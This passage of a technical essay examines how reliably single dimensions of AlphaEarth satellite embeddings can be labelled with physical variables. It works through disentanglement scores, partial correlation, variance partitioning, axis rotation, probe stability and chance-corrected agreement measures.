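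*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) avoids the scaling problem by reversing the probe, so that the variables predict the model's internal numbers. Ordinary probes of the paper's example, a speech model, recover the speaker's identity with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, but the two tasks have no common scale, so these figures don't show that the speaker matters more in the model. Shen and colleagues instead predict the internal numbers from all the variables together, refit without one variable, and record how much more variance goes unexplained. If an analyst did this for a single embedding dimension, every score in its row would be a share of the same quantity, that dimension's variance.

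van der Plas and colleagues ran a regression in this direction on their British AlphaEarth sample. Nine land cover classes and elevation together explained 46% of the variance of the embedding dimensions on average. More than half of the variation in a typical dimension therefore had no linear relationship with any of the ten variables, which is a reason to treat even a well-supported label as a partial description.

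### Scores for whole rows and columns

A label records only which cell is largest. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed two scores that use every cell. Disentanglement summarises the rows and is high when each dimension matters for only one variable. Completeness summarises the columns and is high when each variable depends on only one dimension.

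For disentanglement, let sᵢⱼ be the importance of dimension i for variable j, and let K be the number of variables. The first step turns each row into shares:

pᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ / (sum of row i)

The second step measures how concentrated the shares are, using entropy:

disentanglement of dimension i = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · log_K pᵢⱼ

The result is 1 if one variable has all the importance in the row and 0 if all variables have equal shares. The overall score is an average over the dimensions, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance in the matrix. These weights can affect the score a good deal. When Eastwood and Williams tested principal component analysis, one of its ten dimensions scored 1.00, but the overall score was only 0.29. Completeness applies the same formula to each column, with the number of dimensions as the base of the logarithm, and takes an unweighted average over the variables.

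In the two-by-two example, the column shares for D1 are 0.57 and 0.38. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.60 and 0.40, for a disentanglement of 0.03. D2 and the matrix as a whole also score 0.03. With the raw importances, D2 scores 0.22 and the matrix scores 0.14, so the scale changes the disentanglement score as well as the label. Completeness is 0.01 for temperature and 0.05 for night lights on either scale, an average of 0.03. Scores this close to zero suggest that neither dimension should be given a one-word name.

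The definition in *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) requires the matrix to have "appropriate normalization". Eastwood and Williams themselves used two kinds. For lasso, they standardised the inputs and targets and took the absolute weights, so the columns could have different totals. For random forests, they used each dimension's share of the splits, so every column summed to 1. They tested both on computer-generated pictures of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values. Principal component analysis scored 0.29 for disentanglement with lasso and 0.50 with random forests, and a variational autoencoder scored 0.67 and 0.86. Each comparison used the same embeddings, so the difference came from the probe and its scale.

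Eastwood and Williams added a third score, informativeness, which is the probe's prediction error. This score also depends on the probe, since a weak probe can miss information that the embedding contains. For this reason, *DCI-ES* (2022) adds a separate measure, explicitness, to the framework.

### How reliable are these scores?

For judging a label, the gap between the two largest scores in a dimension's row is more informative than entropy. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects that a dimension should score high if it follows one variable well and all the others equally poorly, but entropy can give it a low score. For example, if one dimension has a share of 0.50 for precipitation and 0.02 for each of 25 other variables, its disentanglement is only 0.29, although precipitation's share is 25 times as large as any other. A dimension split evenly between two of the 26 variables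 scores 0.79, although no single label suits it.

Which model ranks first also depends on the score. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compared five models on a standard set of images of simple shapes. One model came first on the Eastwood and Williams disentanglement score and one other measure, while another came first on two measures based on the gap between the leading dimensions.

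Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, explain when such scores fail. They constructed embeddings directly from known variables, so they knew the right answer and no training was involved. The disentanglement score had several faults:

- **Related variables lower it.** If one variable is the cube of another, a flexible probe can predict either one from either dimension. The importance spreads over both, and a perfect embedding scores below 1. A linear probe avoids this, because it cannot turn a number into its cube.
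- **Missing variables may not affect it.** Joshi and colleagues prove that an embedding can approach a perfect score while omitting some variables altogether, because those variables have almost no importance in the matrix. The proof does not hold if the analyst scales every column to sum to 1, since a missing variable then counts as much as any other.
- **Extra dimensions can raise it.** When every dimension was a mixture of all the variables, the score should have been low. It rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per variable to about 0.80 with ten.

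The first and third faults matter for AlphaEarth because it has about 2.5 dimensions for each of Rahman's 26 variables, and many of those variables are closely related. When dimensions outnumber variables, Joshi and colleagues recommend using several scores and comparing them with the scores for an embedding of random numbers. They prefer R² for correlated variables, but the R² of a whole embedding doesn't show which dimension to name after which variable.

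Disentanglement can stay high even when variables are correlated. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) varied the correlation between known concepts and found high disentanglement but relatively low completeness for every method it tested. Most features captured one concept, but each concept was spread over several features. Even when a row label is correct, a reader can therefore be misled into thinking that the concept appears only in that dimension.

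### When several variables fit equally well

Scaling can't settle the label of a dimension that has nearly the same score for several variables. In the Spearman matrix, A57 scores 0.78 for precipitation, 0.76 for leaf area index and 0.74 for dew point, and A40 scores 0.78 for both daytime temperature and soil carbon.

With a million samples, A57's lead of 0.02 may well be larger than the random sampling error, but other choices could easily reverse it. The correlation with precipitation alone ranged from about 0.76 to 0.82 between years, though leaf area's correlation may have varied with it, leaving the order unchanged. Map quality also matters, because errors in a map weaken its correlations. The precipitation map has a resolution of 4 km and the leaf area map 500 m. If errors made up 5% of the variance in the leaf area map and none in the precipitation map, leaf area's true correlation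 would be about 0.76/√0.95, or 0.78, eliminating the lead.

The label also depends on which variables the researcher included, even if the embedding stays the same. A57 would be labeled a leaf area dimension if the dataset had no precipitation variable, and A40 would probably be labeled a soil carbon dimension if it had no daytime temperature.

Joshi and colleagues use an electrical circuit to show why there may be no single correct label. Temperature determines resistance, and current times resistance gives voltage, so only two of the four quantities can vary freely. A dimension that follows voltage can therefore be correctly described either as voltage or in terms of temperature and current alone. The appropriate description depends on its purpose and "cannot be determined from the representation alone". The same difficulty arises when rainfall, leaf area and humidity vary together across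 a continent, although no exact equations link them.

AlphaEarth's embeddings do not separate such properties cleanly either. In *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, Rahman, Barrett and Last tried to change one property at a time, for example to make a place wetter. They moved the place's embedding in the local direction most correlated with that property, then looked up the real place with the nearest embedding. Other properties also changed substantially.

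### Partial correlation

One way to separate overlapping variables is to ask whether a dimension still follows one of them after allowing for another. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out the calculation, which for A57 and precipitation, controlling for leaf area, would be:

1. For the Spearman version, replace all values with their ranks.
2. Predict A57 from leaf area by linear regression, and keep the errors.
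3. Predict precipitation from leaf area in the same way, and keep the errors.
4. Correlate the two sets of errors.

With a single control variable, the three ordinary correlations are enough. For a dimension z, a variable x and a control c:

partial correlation = (r_zx − r_zc · r_xc) / √[(1 − r_zc²)(1 − r_xc²)]

Rahman does not report the correlation between precipitation and leaf area, so suppose it is 0.80. A57's partial correlation with precipitation, controlling for leaf area, is then (0.78 − 0.76 × 0.80) / √(0.42 × 0.36), or 0.44. Its partial correlation with leaf area, controlling for precipitation, is 0.36. Precipitation's lead grows from 0.02 to 0.08, but it looks more decisive than it is because the calculation also magnifies small errors. If the original correlation with precipitation were 0.76 instead of 0.78, the partial correlation would fall from 0.44 to 0.39.

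It also changes the question. Take an invented dimension that follows elevation closely and responds to nothing else about the climate. Let elevation e have a variance of 1, and let

temperature = −0.8e + 0.6u
dimension = −0.9e + 0.44n

where u is everything else that affects temperature, such as latitude, and n is noise. The dimension's correlation with temperature is 0.72, but its partial correlation, controlling for elevation, is 0. Both numbers are correct. The dimension does tell cold places from warm ones across the country, but it can't do so among places at the same height. Mountains are cold because they are high, so removing the effect of elevation also removes much of what people mean by differences in temperature. A researcher who wants a rough temperature map should use the ordinary correlation. The partial correlation suits someone who wants to know whether the dimension responds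 to warmth apart from altitude.

Linear regression removes only the linear part of a control variable's effect. *Covariate-adjusted statistical dependence representation through partial copulas* (2026) describes a nonlinear counterpart, the partial copula, which represents the whole remaining relationship instead of reducing it to a single number. Controlling for several variables can also fail. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) simulated a large population whose features were all correlated but had no effect on one another. Regressing out up to eight of them could still leave a false association, particularly when the correlations were strong.

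An analyst can avoid regression by choosing a sample in which the variables are uncorrelated. *ICON decomposition* (2026) used data on 17,713 people, in which systolic blood pressure had a correlation of about 0.4 with age. It used matched resampling to pick a test set in which that correlation was close to 0 and the other correlations changed little. Only six of the concepts had a valid test set. For AlphaEarth, an analyst could pick a set of places in which elevation and temperature are uncorrelated. This requires enough warm highlands and cold lowlands, and the sample would no longer represent the country.

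### Variance partitioning

Partial correlation still produces one number for each variable. Variance partitioning shows how much of a dimension's variation the variables explain separately and how much they explain in common. It takes three regressions that predict the dimension, one from precipitation, one from leaf area and one from both:

precipitation only = R²(both) − R²(leaf area)
leaf area only = R²(both) − R²(precipitation)
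shared = R²(precipitation) + R²(leaf area) − R²(both)

With the same assumed correlation of 0.80, the R² from both variables is 0.66, and the variance in A57's ranks divides as follows:

- precipitation only: 8%
- leaf area only: 5%
- shared: 53%
- neither: 34%

"Leaf area" explains most of what "precipitation" explains about A57, and does so equally well. No further calculation on these data can assign the shared 53% to either label. Shen and colleagues apply the same logic to language models, where many words nearly always have the same grammatical category. They propose removing word identity, grammatical category, and then both from the regression to see whether grammatical category explains anything that word identity doesn't.

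The shared part is not always a true portion of the variance, because it can be negative. This happens when two variables explain more variance together than the sum of what each explains alone, as in suppression. The number of explained parts also grows from three with two variables to more than 67 million with 26, so a full partition is practical only after the researcher groups the variables.

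### Grouping near-synonyms

Grouping works well when the top-scoring variables measure nearly the same thing. A48's top three, EVI, leaf area index and NDVI, score within 0.02 of one another, so the choice among them is close to arbitrary. All three belong to Rahman's vegetation group, so "vegetation" is a much safer label than "EVI".

The same groups do not help with A57 or A40. A57's four strongest reported correlations are with precipitation, leaf area, dew point and elevation, which belong to the climate, vegetation, temperature and terrain groups respectively. A40's two leading variables belong to temperature and soil. Rahman grouped the variables by subject, but the ties arise because the variables vary together across the United States. An analyst could instead group variables by their correlations with one another. A57 might then get a label such as "wet, leafy lowland". This label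 fits its scores better but is less specific, and it may not suit a region where wet places are high or bare.

Grouping variables also reintroduces a scaling problem. If a group's score is the largest score among its members, a group of six variables has more chances to get the top score in a row than a group of two. Averaging the members' scores avoids that advantage but penalises a group that contains one strong variable and several weak ones. For a near-tie, listing the leading variables with their signed correlations is more informative than printing either the top variable or the group.

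## Do single dimensions have stable meanings at all?

AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions are one set of axes for describing points on a sphere, and a rotated set would describe the same points equally well. If nothing in the training favoured this set, A57's relationship with rainfall is partly an accident of which axes the training produced.

### Turning the axes

Take an embedding in which D1 is precipitation p and D2 is elevation e, and suppose the two variables are independent, each with a variance of 1. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

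new D1 = (p + e)/√2
new D2 = (e − p)/√2

The new D1 has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with both variables. The new D2 has a correlation of 0.71 with elevation and −0.71 with precipitation. Neither dimension has a label now, although both had a perfect one before the turn.

The embedding still holds the same information. Two places that differ by 3 in precipitation and 4 in elevation are 5 apart on the old axes. On the new axes they differ by 4.95 and 0.71, so the distance is still 5. A linear probe still predicts precipitation perfectly, as (new D1 − new D2)/√2. Ridge regression also gives the same predictions, because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 on either set of axes. Lasso's predictions can change, because it penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 on the old axes and 1.41 on the new ones. A random forest's predictions can change too, because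 each split uses one dimension at a time and it takes many splits to approximate a diagonal boundary.

After a turn of 20 degrees, D1 would still have a correlation of 0.94 with precipitation and only 0.34 with elevation. Its label would still be "precipitation" at 44 degrees, where the correlations would be 0.72 and 0.69, but would change to "elevation" by 46 degrees. In 64 dimensions, a turn can spread a variable across all of them. A variable that depends equally on 64 independent dimensions has a correlation of only 1/√64, or 0.125, with each, even if a linear probe predicts it perfectly.

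### When does training fix the axes?

Researchers call a set of axes privileged if something about the model sets it apart from a rotated set. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the usual cause is an activation function, a simple operation that a network applies to each number separately, such as replacing negative values with zero. Rotating the axes changes which values are negative, so the result depends on which axes the network uses. This encourages features to line up with the existing axes, but they often don't. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested whether activation functions are the cause by building them around other sets of axes. After training, the activations clustered around those axes instead of the standard ones.

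Without such a function, a rotation has no effect on what the network can do. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the argument for a linear layer. If the layer computes W₁x, we can rotate its output to OW₁x and replace the next layer's weights W₂ with W₂O⁻¹. The two changes cancel, leaving the network's output the same, so a single unit in that layer could represent anything.

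Training can still favour some axes in practice. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*) studied 12 language models at a point in the network where no activation function acts on the separate numbers. They took known linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, matched each one to the single axis most correlated with it, and scored the match on held-out examples. They then repeated the procedure with randomly rotated axes, and also searched for the rotation that gave the best matches.

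The models' own axes did slightly better than random ones, with an average gain in correlation between 0.018 and 0.054, depending on the kind of feature. The best rotation did better than the models' own axes for every model and kind of feature, generally by a wide margin. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes "partially canonical". The advantage over random axes was close to zero before training and grew during it. De Varda and colleagues suggest that one source is Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the existing axes differently from rotated ones.

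A privileged axis also may not reappear when a model is retrained. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image networks that differed only in their random starting values and found that they were more similar along their own axes than along rotated ones. But the similarity can be weak. De Varda and colleagues compared two copies of a small language model trained from different random seeds, and found that the correlation between a unit and its best match in the other copy averaged only 0.30.

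### AlphaEarth's axes

Almost every part of AlphaEarth's training treats all directions alike. The terms that compare embeddings use dot products, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Brown and colleagues added noise that spreads equally in every direction to each embedding before decoding it. The decoders are small networks with two hidden layers, and their first layer can compensate for a rotation.

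There are two possible exceptions. First, Brown and colleagues trained the model with Adam, which might slightly favour the existing axes, as in the language models. Second, their formula for the uniformity term is ambiguous. They describe the term as using the absolute value of a dot product between whole embeddings, but the printed sum runs from 1 to 64, the number of dimensions. If the code took absolute values dimension by dimension, the axes would matter. For example, the embeddings (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a dot product of 0, but the absolute values of their separate products add up to 1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees would reduce that sum to 0, so training would favour the turned axes. The code probably follows the description in words, which gives training no such preference.

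The stability that Rahman found from year to year does not show that single dimensions have stable meanings, because the same trained encoder produced the embeddings for every year. A retrained AlphaEarth could perform just as well with a quite different A57.

The test by de Varda and colleagues would work on AlphaEarth, since it needs only the embeddings and the physical variables, but Rahman's studies do not include it. Benson and colleagues made a related comparison using land-cover, soil and climate-zone maps, whose classes they sorted into 20 groups such as water, cropland and wetland. They counted a dimension as aligned with a group if its value alone could separate some class in the group from other pixels. The threshold was a 65% chance of correctly ranking a random pair of pixels, one from the class and one from outside it, where guessing gives 50%. The median AlphaEarth dimension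 was aligned with 12 of the 20 groups, compared with 9 for the median principal component. Principal components are one particular rotation of the same embedding, so the original axes are no cleaner than this rotation, although the median dimension in both was aligned with several groups.

### How many directions do the 64 dimensions cover?

Rahman, Barrett and Last, in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, measured how widely the embedding's variance is spread. They used the participation ratio:

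PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along principal component i. Two components with equal variance give a ratio of (1 + 1)²/(1 + 1) = 2. With variances of 3 and 1, the ratio is 16/10 = 1.6, and with all the variance in one component it is 1. Across the contiguous United States, AlphaEarth's ratio is 13.3, so its variance is spread about as widely as if it were divided equally among 13 uncorrelated directions.

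All 64 dimensions could still carry information with a ratio of 13.3. If they all had the same variance, a typical correlation of about 0.25 between pairs would be enough to lower the ratio to that level. Only 47 of the 2,016 pairs have a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value. A direction with little variance can also carry useful information, such as the difference between two crops.

Other measures give lower numbers. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many numbers are needed to describe an embedding, allowing for curved relationships among the dimensions. For AlphaEarth, four estimators gave values from 4.7 to 9.5 on a worldwide set of image locations. In the British sample of van der Plas and colleagues, the participation ratio stayed below 10 and rose as they added more places. The correlations among dimensions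 therefore depend partly on which landscapes the sample includes.

The participation ratio is the same on any rotated set of axes, so it cannot show whether AlphaEarth's own axes are special. But when variance is this uneven, even randomly rotated axes can include one that correlates strongly with a physical variable. The first principal component holds 17.6% of the variance in the American data, and Rahman, Barrett and Last describe it as a moisture and vegetation gradient. If we rotated the 64 axes at random, the squared weights of this component on the new axes would add up to 1, and the largest would typically be about 0.1. The axis with that weight would get 0.1 × 17.6%, or 1.8% of the total variance, from the first component and about 1.2% from all the others. Its correlation with the moisture gradient would be √(1.8/3.0), or about 0.77.

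So a random set of axes would probably include one that closely follows the main moisture gradient. A57's correlation of 0.78 with precipitation is therefore weak evidence that training gave A57 a special role.

### Does one direction serve a whole country?

A direction is a weighted combination of dimensions, such as the one a linear probe uses to make predictions. Rahman, Barrett and Last asked whether the direction for a variable stays the same from place to place. They fitted national ridge probes, which all had an R² of at least 0.84, and separate local probes around 500 places. Each local probe used only the 100 nearest neighbours of its place, which spanned about 25 to 50 km. They compared each local probe with the national one using the cosine similarity of the weights, which is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

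| Variable | Similarity of local and national directions | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| Precipitation | 0.14 | 82° |
| Air temperature | 0.21 | 78° |
| EVI | 0.28 | 74° |
| Elevation | 0.36 | 69° |
| Two random directions | 0.10 | 84° |

The last row comes from √(2/(π · 64)), the average absolute cosine between random directions in 64 dimensions. The paper correctly uses 0.10 for the probes, but elsewhere it gives the result of the same formula as 0.125, which is 1/√64, the root-mean-square cosine. The error affects another comparison in the paper, between the first principal component of each neighbourhood and that of the country. The paper describes their average similarity of 0.169 as barely above the baseline of 0.125, but it is about 1.7 times the correct baseline of 0.10.

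Rahman, Barrett and Last offer two possible explanations for the low similarities. The embeddings may lie on a curved surface, so that the direction corresponding to "wetter" changes across it. Or the relationships between physical variables may differ by region, with rain going together with forest in one place and with altitude in another. They do not choose between them, but conclude that either way, looking up similar real places is more reliable than constructing new embeddings by arithmetic.

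But the directions could differ this much even if one formula held everywhere. Suppose a variable equals z₁ + z₂ across the whole country, but z₂ is constant in one valley. A probe fitted only in that valley would give z₂ no weight, so its direction would be (1, 0), while the national direction is (0.71, 0.71). Their similarity is only 0.71, although the relationship is identical. AlphaEarth neighbourhoods have an average participation ratio of 10.0, which means the embeddings in a neighbourhood vary mainly in about ten directions. If each neighbourhood varied in only ten directions, unrelated to the national one, a perfect local probe would typically have a similarity of √(10/64), or 0.40, to the national direction, which is close to the 0.36 found for elevation.

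Noise is another explanation, because each local probe fits 64 weights to 100 points. If the neighbourhood varied equally in all 64 directions and the embedding truly explained a fifth of a variable's local variance, an ordinary regression on 100 points would find a direction with a similarity of only about 0.34 to the right one. The local probes for precipitation had a median R² of 0.93, but the paper does not state that this score comes from held-out points. An unpenalised regression of this size, fitted to pure noise and scored on its own training points, would reach an average R² of about 0.65.

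The order of the variables in the table fits this explanation. Precipitation changes little over 25 to 50 km, so a local probe has little variation to learn from, whereas elevation can change a lot. The order would also fit a real difference between regions.

The ridge penalty reduces the noise but can itself distort the direction. Rahman, Barrett and Last used the same penalty, 1.0, at every scale. If they left the embeddings at their published scale, a dimension with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have a sum of squares of 121,000 over 12.1 million samples and 1 over 100 samples. The penalty would hardly change that dimension's weight in the national fit but would halve it in the local one. The weights of dimensions that vary less would shrink more, which would turn the local direction towards the dimensions that vary most in that area.

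A split-half test would measure the noise by randomly dividing the points around a place in two, fitting a probe to each half, and comparing the two directions. If the halves agreed closely with each other but not with the national probe, noise could not be the cause of the disagreement. The neighbourhoods would have to be larger, since half of 100 points is fewer than the number of weights. The study reports no such test. It did repeat the principal component analysis with up to 2,000 neighbours, and the similarity to the national component rose only from 0.15 to 0.21. Noise alone is unlikely to explain why the similarity stayed so low. But the first component is the direction of greatest variation in a neighbourhood, which can differ between plains and mountains even when each variable keeps its direction.

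Scoring the national probe inside each neighbourhood would be more informative. If the probe still predicted local differences in rainfall, one direction would work for the whole country, whatever its angle to the local probes.

### Does a dimension keep its role from task to task?

Benavides-Martínez and colleagues tested stability in another way, with 130,000 land-cover runs across many places. In each run, they picked a continent at random, drew a rectangle around a place with the target class, and trained one of four tree-based classifiers. For each class, they counted how often each dimension was among the two most important by the impurity score. A dimension picked at random from the 64 would be in the top two in 3.1% of runs (2/64).

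The paper prints these shares for five dimensions, and these are the six largest:

| Class | Dimension | Share of runs in the top two | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and ice | A03 | 15.8% | 5.1 |
| Permanent water | A64 | 13.9% | 4.4 |
| Built-up land | A02 | 10.9% | 3.5 |
| Herbaceous wetland | A04 | 10.9% | 3.5 |
| Permanent water | A02 | 9.8% | 3.1 |
| Shrubland | A03 | 8.9% | 2.9 |

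Google and Rahman number the dimensions A00 to A63, but Benavides-Martínez and colleagues number them A01 to A64. Their A64 is therefore probably Google's A63, and their A57, which they associate with moss and lichen, is probably not the A57 that Rahman labels "precipitation".

The shares are well above chance, so the dimensions do have different roles. But the shares are also far below 100%. A64, the study's only specialist dimension for water, ranks outside the top two in 86% of the water runs. Redundancy may explain some of this, if several dimensions can fill the same role. Either way, the most important dimension for finding water depends on the place and the classifier.

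This changes how to read the finding that 2 to 12 dimensions give 98% of the full performance. Water needs two dimensions, mangroves four, and shrubland and moss twelve each. But every run used its own ranking, so for water, the best two dimensions in each run were enough on average, and that pair could differ between runs. The study nevertheless turns the counts into fixed sets by taking the dimensions that ranked in the top two most often for each class.

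A dimension in only one of those sets is labelled a "specialist", and a dimension in several is labelled a "generalist" of some degree. The study finds 20 specialists and 23 generalists, and leaves 21 dimensions unlabelled. The printed shares show that these categories are rough. A02 is unlabelled, although it ranks in the top two for both built-up land and water about three times as often as expected by chance. A03 has the largest share in the table, but it is one of three "high-generalists", which the paper describes as contributing little to any single class.

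Benavides-Martínez and colleagues call their labels task-dependent approximations, not fixed meanings, and expect some dimensions' roles to change within a single region. Roles also seem to differ between regions of the United States. Rahman, Barrett and Last found that A59, A15 and A27 contributed most to local variation in the Great Plains, while A48, A18 and A11 contributed most in the Pacific Northwest.

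### Meanings that a pixel-by-pixel score misses

A dimension may also have a consistent meaning that no column of the score matrix describes. Correlation compares a dimension's value at a pixel with a variable's value at the same pixel. AlphaEarth's encoder also uses the surrounding pixels, so a dimension can reflect how a landscape is arranged.

Van der Plas and colleagues looked for such responses by taking a window of 21 by 21 pixels around each pixel of a map, such as one of tree cover, and multiplying the window by the embedding value at its centre. Averaging these windows gives a small picture, called a tuning surface, that shows where trees tend to be around a pixel when its embedding value is high.

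The tuning surface for trees showed that feature 47 responds positively to the northern edges of woods and negatively to the southern edges. Pixels on either edge can have the same tree cover, so the opposite responses cancel out in an ordinary correlation with tree cover. Feature 47 would then look almost unrelated to trees at woodland edges, where its response to them is most specific.

Shade could plausibly explain why feature 47 is positive at the northern edges of woods. In Britain the sun is in the south, so these edges are dark. Open water is also dark, and feature 47 is positive there too. If shade is the cause, the response to woodland edges should be reversed in New Zealand, and a label such as "northern woodland edge" would be correct only in the northern hemisphere.

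Van der Plas and colleagues report that ten land cover and elevation variables explain 46% of the variance in the 64 embedding dimensions by regression. No other linear use of those variables could explain more. They also report 60% from canonical correlation analysis, which looks for combinations of dimensions and combinations of variables that correlate as strongly as possible with each other. This 60% is the share of variance recovered when the 64 dimensions are rebuilt from ten combinations of the dimensions themselves, chosen for their correlation with the variables. About 40% of the variance lies outside the ten combinations most closely tied to land cover and elevation. The study presents its small British sample as a proof of concept.

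### Labelling directions or groups instead

Labeling directions rather than single dimensions avoids the problem of rotation. In the example at the start, precipitation was D1 before the rotation and (new D1 − new D2)/√2 after it. The weights changed with the axes, but the direction stayed the same. Directions can also capture more about rainfall than A57 alone, because they combine all 64 dimensions.

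However, a probe's direction gives narrower information than a dimension's label. Training a probe for rainfall always produces a rainfall direction, even if a poor one, and doesn't show what else the embedding contains. The direction is also a filter in the sense of Haufe and colleagues, built to cancel everything except rainfall, so it need not be the direction in which embeddings move when a place gets wetter. This may be why Rahman, Barrett and Last had so little success changing a place's properties with probe directions. Moving an embedding by one standard deviation along a probe's direction changed the target property by only 0.007 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.073 along the local principal component most correlated with the property. Converting the probe's weights to a pattern first would be a fairer test.

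Another approach looks for directions without choosing the variables in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list, called a feature, stands for one direction in the original space. Benson and colleagues trained several sparse autoencoders on AlphaEarth, typically with 1,024 features, of which about 16 were nonzero for each pixel. They hoped that each feature would respond to one concept.

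In the version they examined most closely, 80% of the features were aligned with none of the 20 concept groups and 8% with exactly one. Most features therefore fell below the earlier median of 12 groups because they were aligned with no group at all. The features chosen to represent each concept were more specific than the chosen dimensions but worse at detecting the concept, with an average score of 0.75 against 0.84 for the dimensions (0.5 is chance).

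Benson and colleagues also trained an autoencoder whose directions were random and fixed. It did just as well on specificity, with 89% of its features aligned with at most one group. A feature that is zero almost everywhere can hardly match many broad concepts, whatever its direction. Learning the directions did improve reconstruction of the embeddings, reducing the unexplained variance from 22% to 2.7%. So the learned directions describe the data well, but the low number of matches is not evidence that they correspond to natural concepts.

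Many of the features are also regional. One that responds to woody vegetation has 80% of its strongest patches in tropical rainforest climates, and another has 91% in subarctic and continental ones. Benson and colleagues caution that only field data could show whether such features separate types of vegetation or parts of the world. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) also found regional features in models that compute embeddings from map coordinates. One responded to rainforest in the Amazon basin and another to deserts in Australia. Other features were active around the globe, in landscapes with no obvious common theme.

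A group of dimensions can keep its meaning when a rotation mixes its members. If a rotation mixes only D1 and D2, for example, the pair still encodes precipitation and elevation, even if neither dimension has a clear label. Rahman, Barrett and Last favour groups, writing that the physical signal lies in "geometric relationships among groups of dimensions". For instance, A48, A56, A57 and A18 all contribute strongly to the moisture and vegetation component, although the dictionary gives them four different labels. But a rotation of all 64 axes would break up any group, and AlphaEarth's dimensions form a continuum with no clear boundaries between clusters. An analyst who names a group therefore has to decide where it ends, and should report how well its members together predict the variable in its name.

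## How should agreement between methods be measured?

The simplest measure of agreement is exact match, the share of dimensions to which two methods give the same label. Spearman correlation and the random forests gave the same label to 11 of AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions, or 17.2%. This figure alone doesn't show how many matches would occur by chance, whether the other 53 pairs of labels are near-synonyms or unrelated, or how often either method would repeat its own labels on new data.

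### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa compares the observed matches with the number expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matches, and Pₑ is the share expected if the two methods chose their labels independently. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and below-chance agreement gives a negative value.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one outcome is very common. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of image models in scientific fields, uses kappa to check whether two models fail on the same samples. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of samples, even if their errors are unrelated. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares how commercial recommendations from different AI providers fail. The providers' failure labels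 matched in 95.1% of cases, but one label was so common that 93.0% would match by chance, so kappa was only 0.29.

AlphaEarth has 26 possible labels, so few matches occur by chance. If both methods picked each label equally often, Pₑ would be 1/26, or about 2.5 matches in 64. Kappa is then (0.172 − 0.038) / (1 − 0.038), or 0.14. The two methods agree more often than expected by chance, but their agreement is only 14% of the way from chance to perfect.

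This calculation assumes that all labels are equally common, but Spearman gives 26 of its 64 labels to the four temperature variables. An exact correction needs every label in Rahman's dictionary, but we can make a rough one from the published group totals. If we spread each known group total evenly over that group's variables, and each method's remaining labels evenly over the remaining variables, we would expect 2.2 matches by chance, and kappa is still 0.14. The result hardly changes because the two methods favour different groups. If both had used the same ten variables equally often, we would expect 6.4 matches by chance, and kappa would fall to 0.08.

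Kappa should also be reported with an interval, especially when there are few items. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compares an expert ranking of software risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. With 17 entries, a version of kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data cannot rule out chance-level agreement. For AlphaEarth, the usual approximation gives a 90% interval of 0.06 to 0.22, but it treats the 64 labels as independent. If they carried only as much information as 13 independent labels, in line with the embedding's participation ratio of 13.3, the interval would be −0.04 to 0.32. This assumption is pessimistic because most pairs of dimensions are only weakly correlated.

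Agreement also differs greatly between strong and weak dimensions, which a single kappa for the whole embedding doesn't show. Rahman published a chart of the 20 dimensions with the strongest correlations, and it includes all eight matching dimensions named in the paper. So at least 8 of these 20 dimensions match, which gives a kappa of at least 0.38. At most 3 of the other 44 match. By chance, we would expect 1.7 matches among those 44, and three or more about a quarter of the time. So there is no good evidence that the two methods agree beyond chance on these 44 dimensions, which make up over two thirds of the embedding.

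The lack of three-way matches is less informative than it sounds. If the transformer's gradient labels were random, each of the 11 dimensions on which Spearman and the forests agree would have a 25/26 chance of getting a different third label, and the chance of no match on any of them would be (25/26)¹¹, or 0.65. The result therefore doesn't distinguish the gradient labels from random ones, but it does rule out close agreement, because a method that matched each of these dimensions half the time would miss all 11 only once in about 2,000 tries. (Both figures assume independent misses, and the first also assumes equally likely labels.) Kappas between the transformer and each of the other methods, over all 64 dimensions, would be more useful, but the paper doesn't give them.

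### Partial credit for related labels

Exact match treats "EVI" against "NDVI" as badly as "EVI" against "population density". Weighted kappa gives each mismatch a cost, so that near misses count for less:

weighted κ = 1 − (average cost of the observed pairs) / (average cost of randomly matched pairs)

For physical variables, a natural disagreement weight is 1 minus the absolute correlation between the two variables. Suppose two methods each label the same ten dimensions. Two pairs of labels match exactly and get a weight of 0. Five pairs have a correlation of 0.8 and get a weight of 0.2 each, and three pairs are uncorrelated and get a weight of 1 each. The average weight is 0.4. If randomly matched labels would have an average weight of 0.7, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/0.7, or about 0.43.

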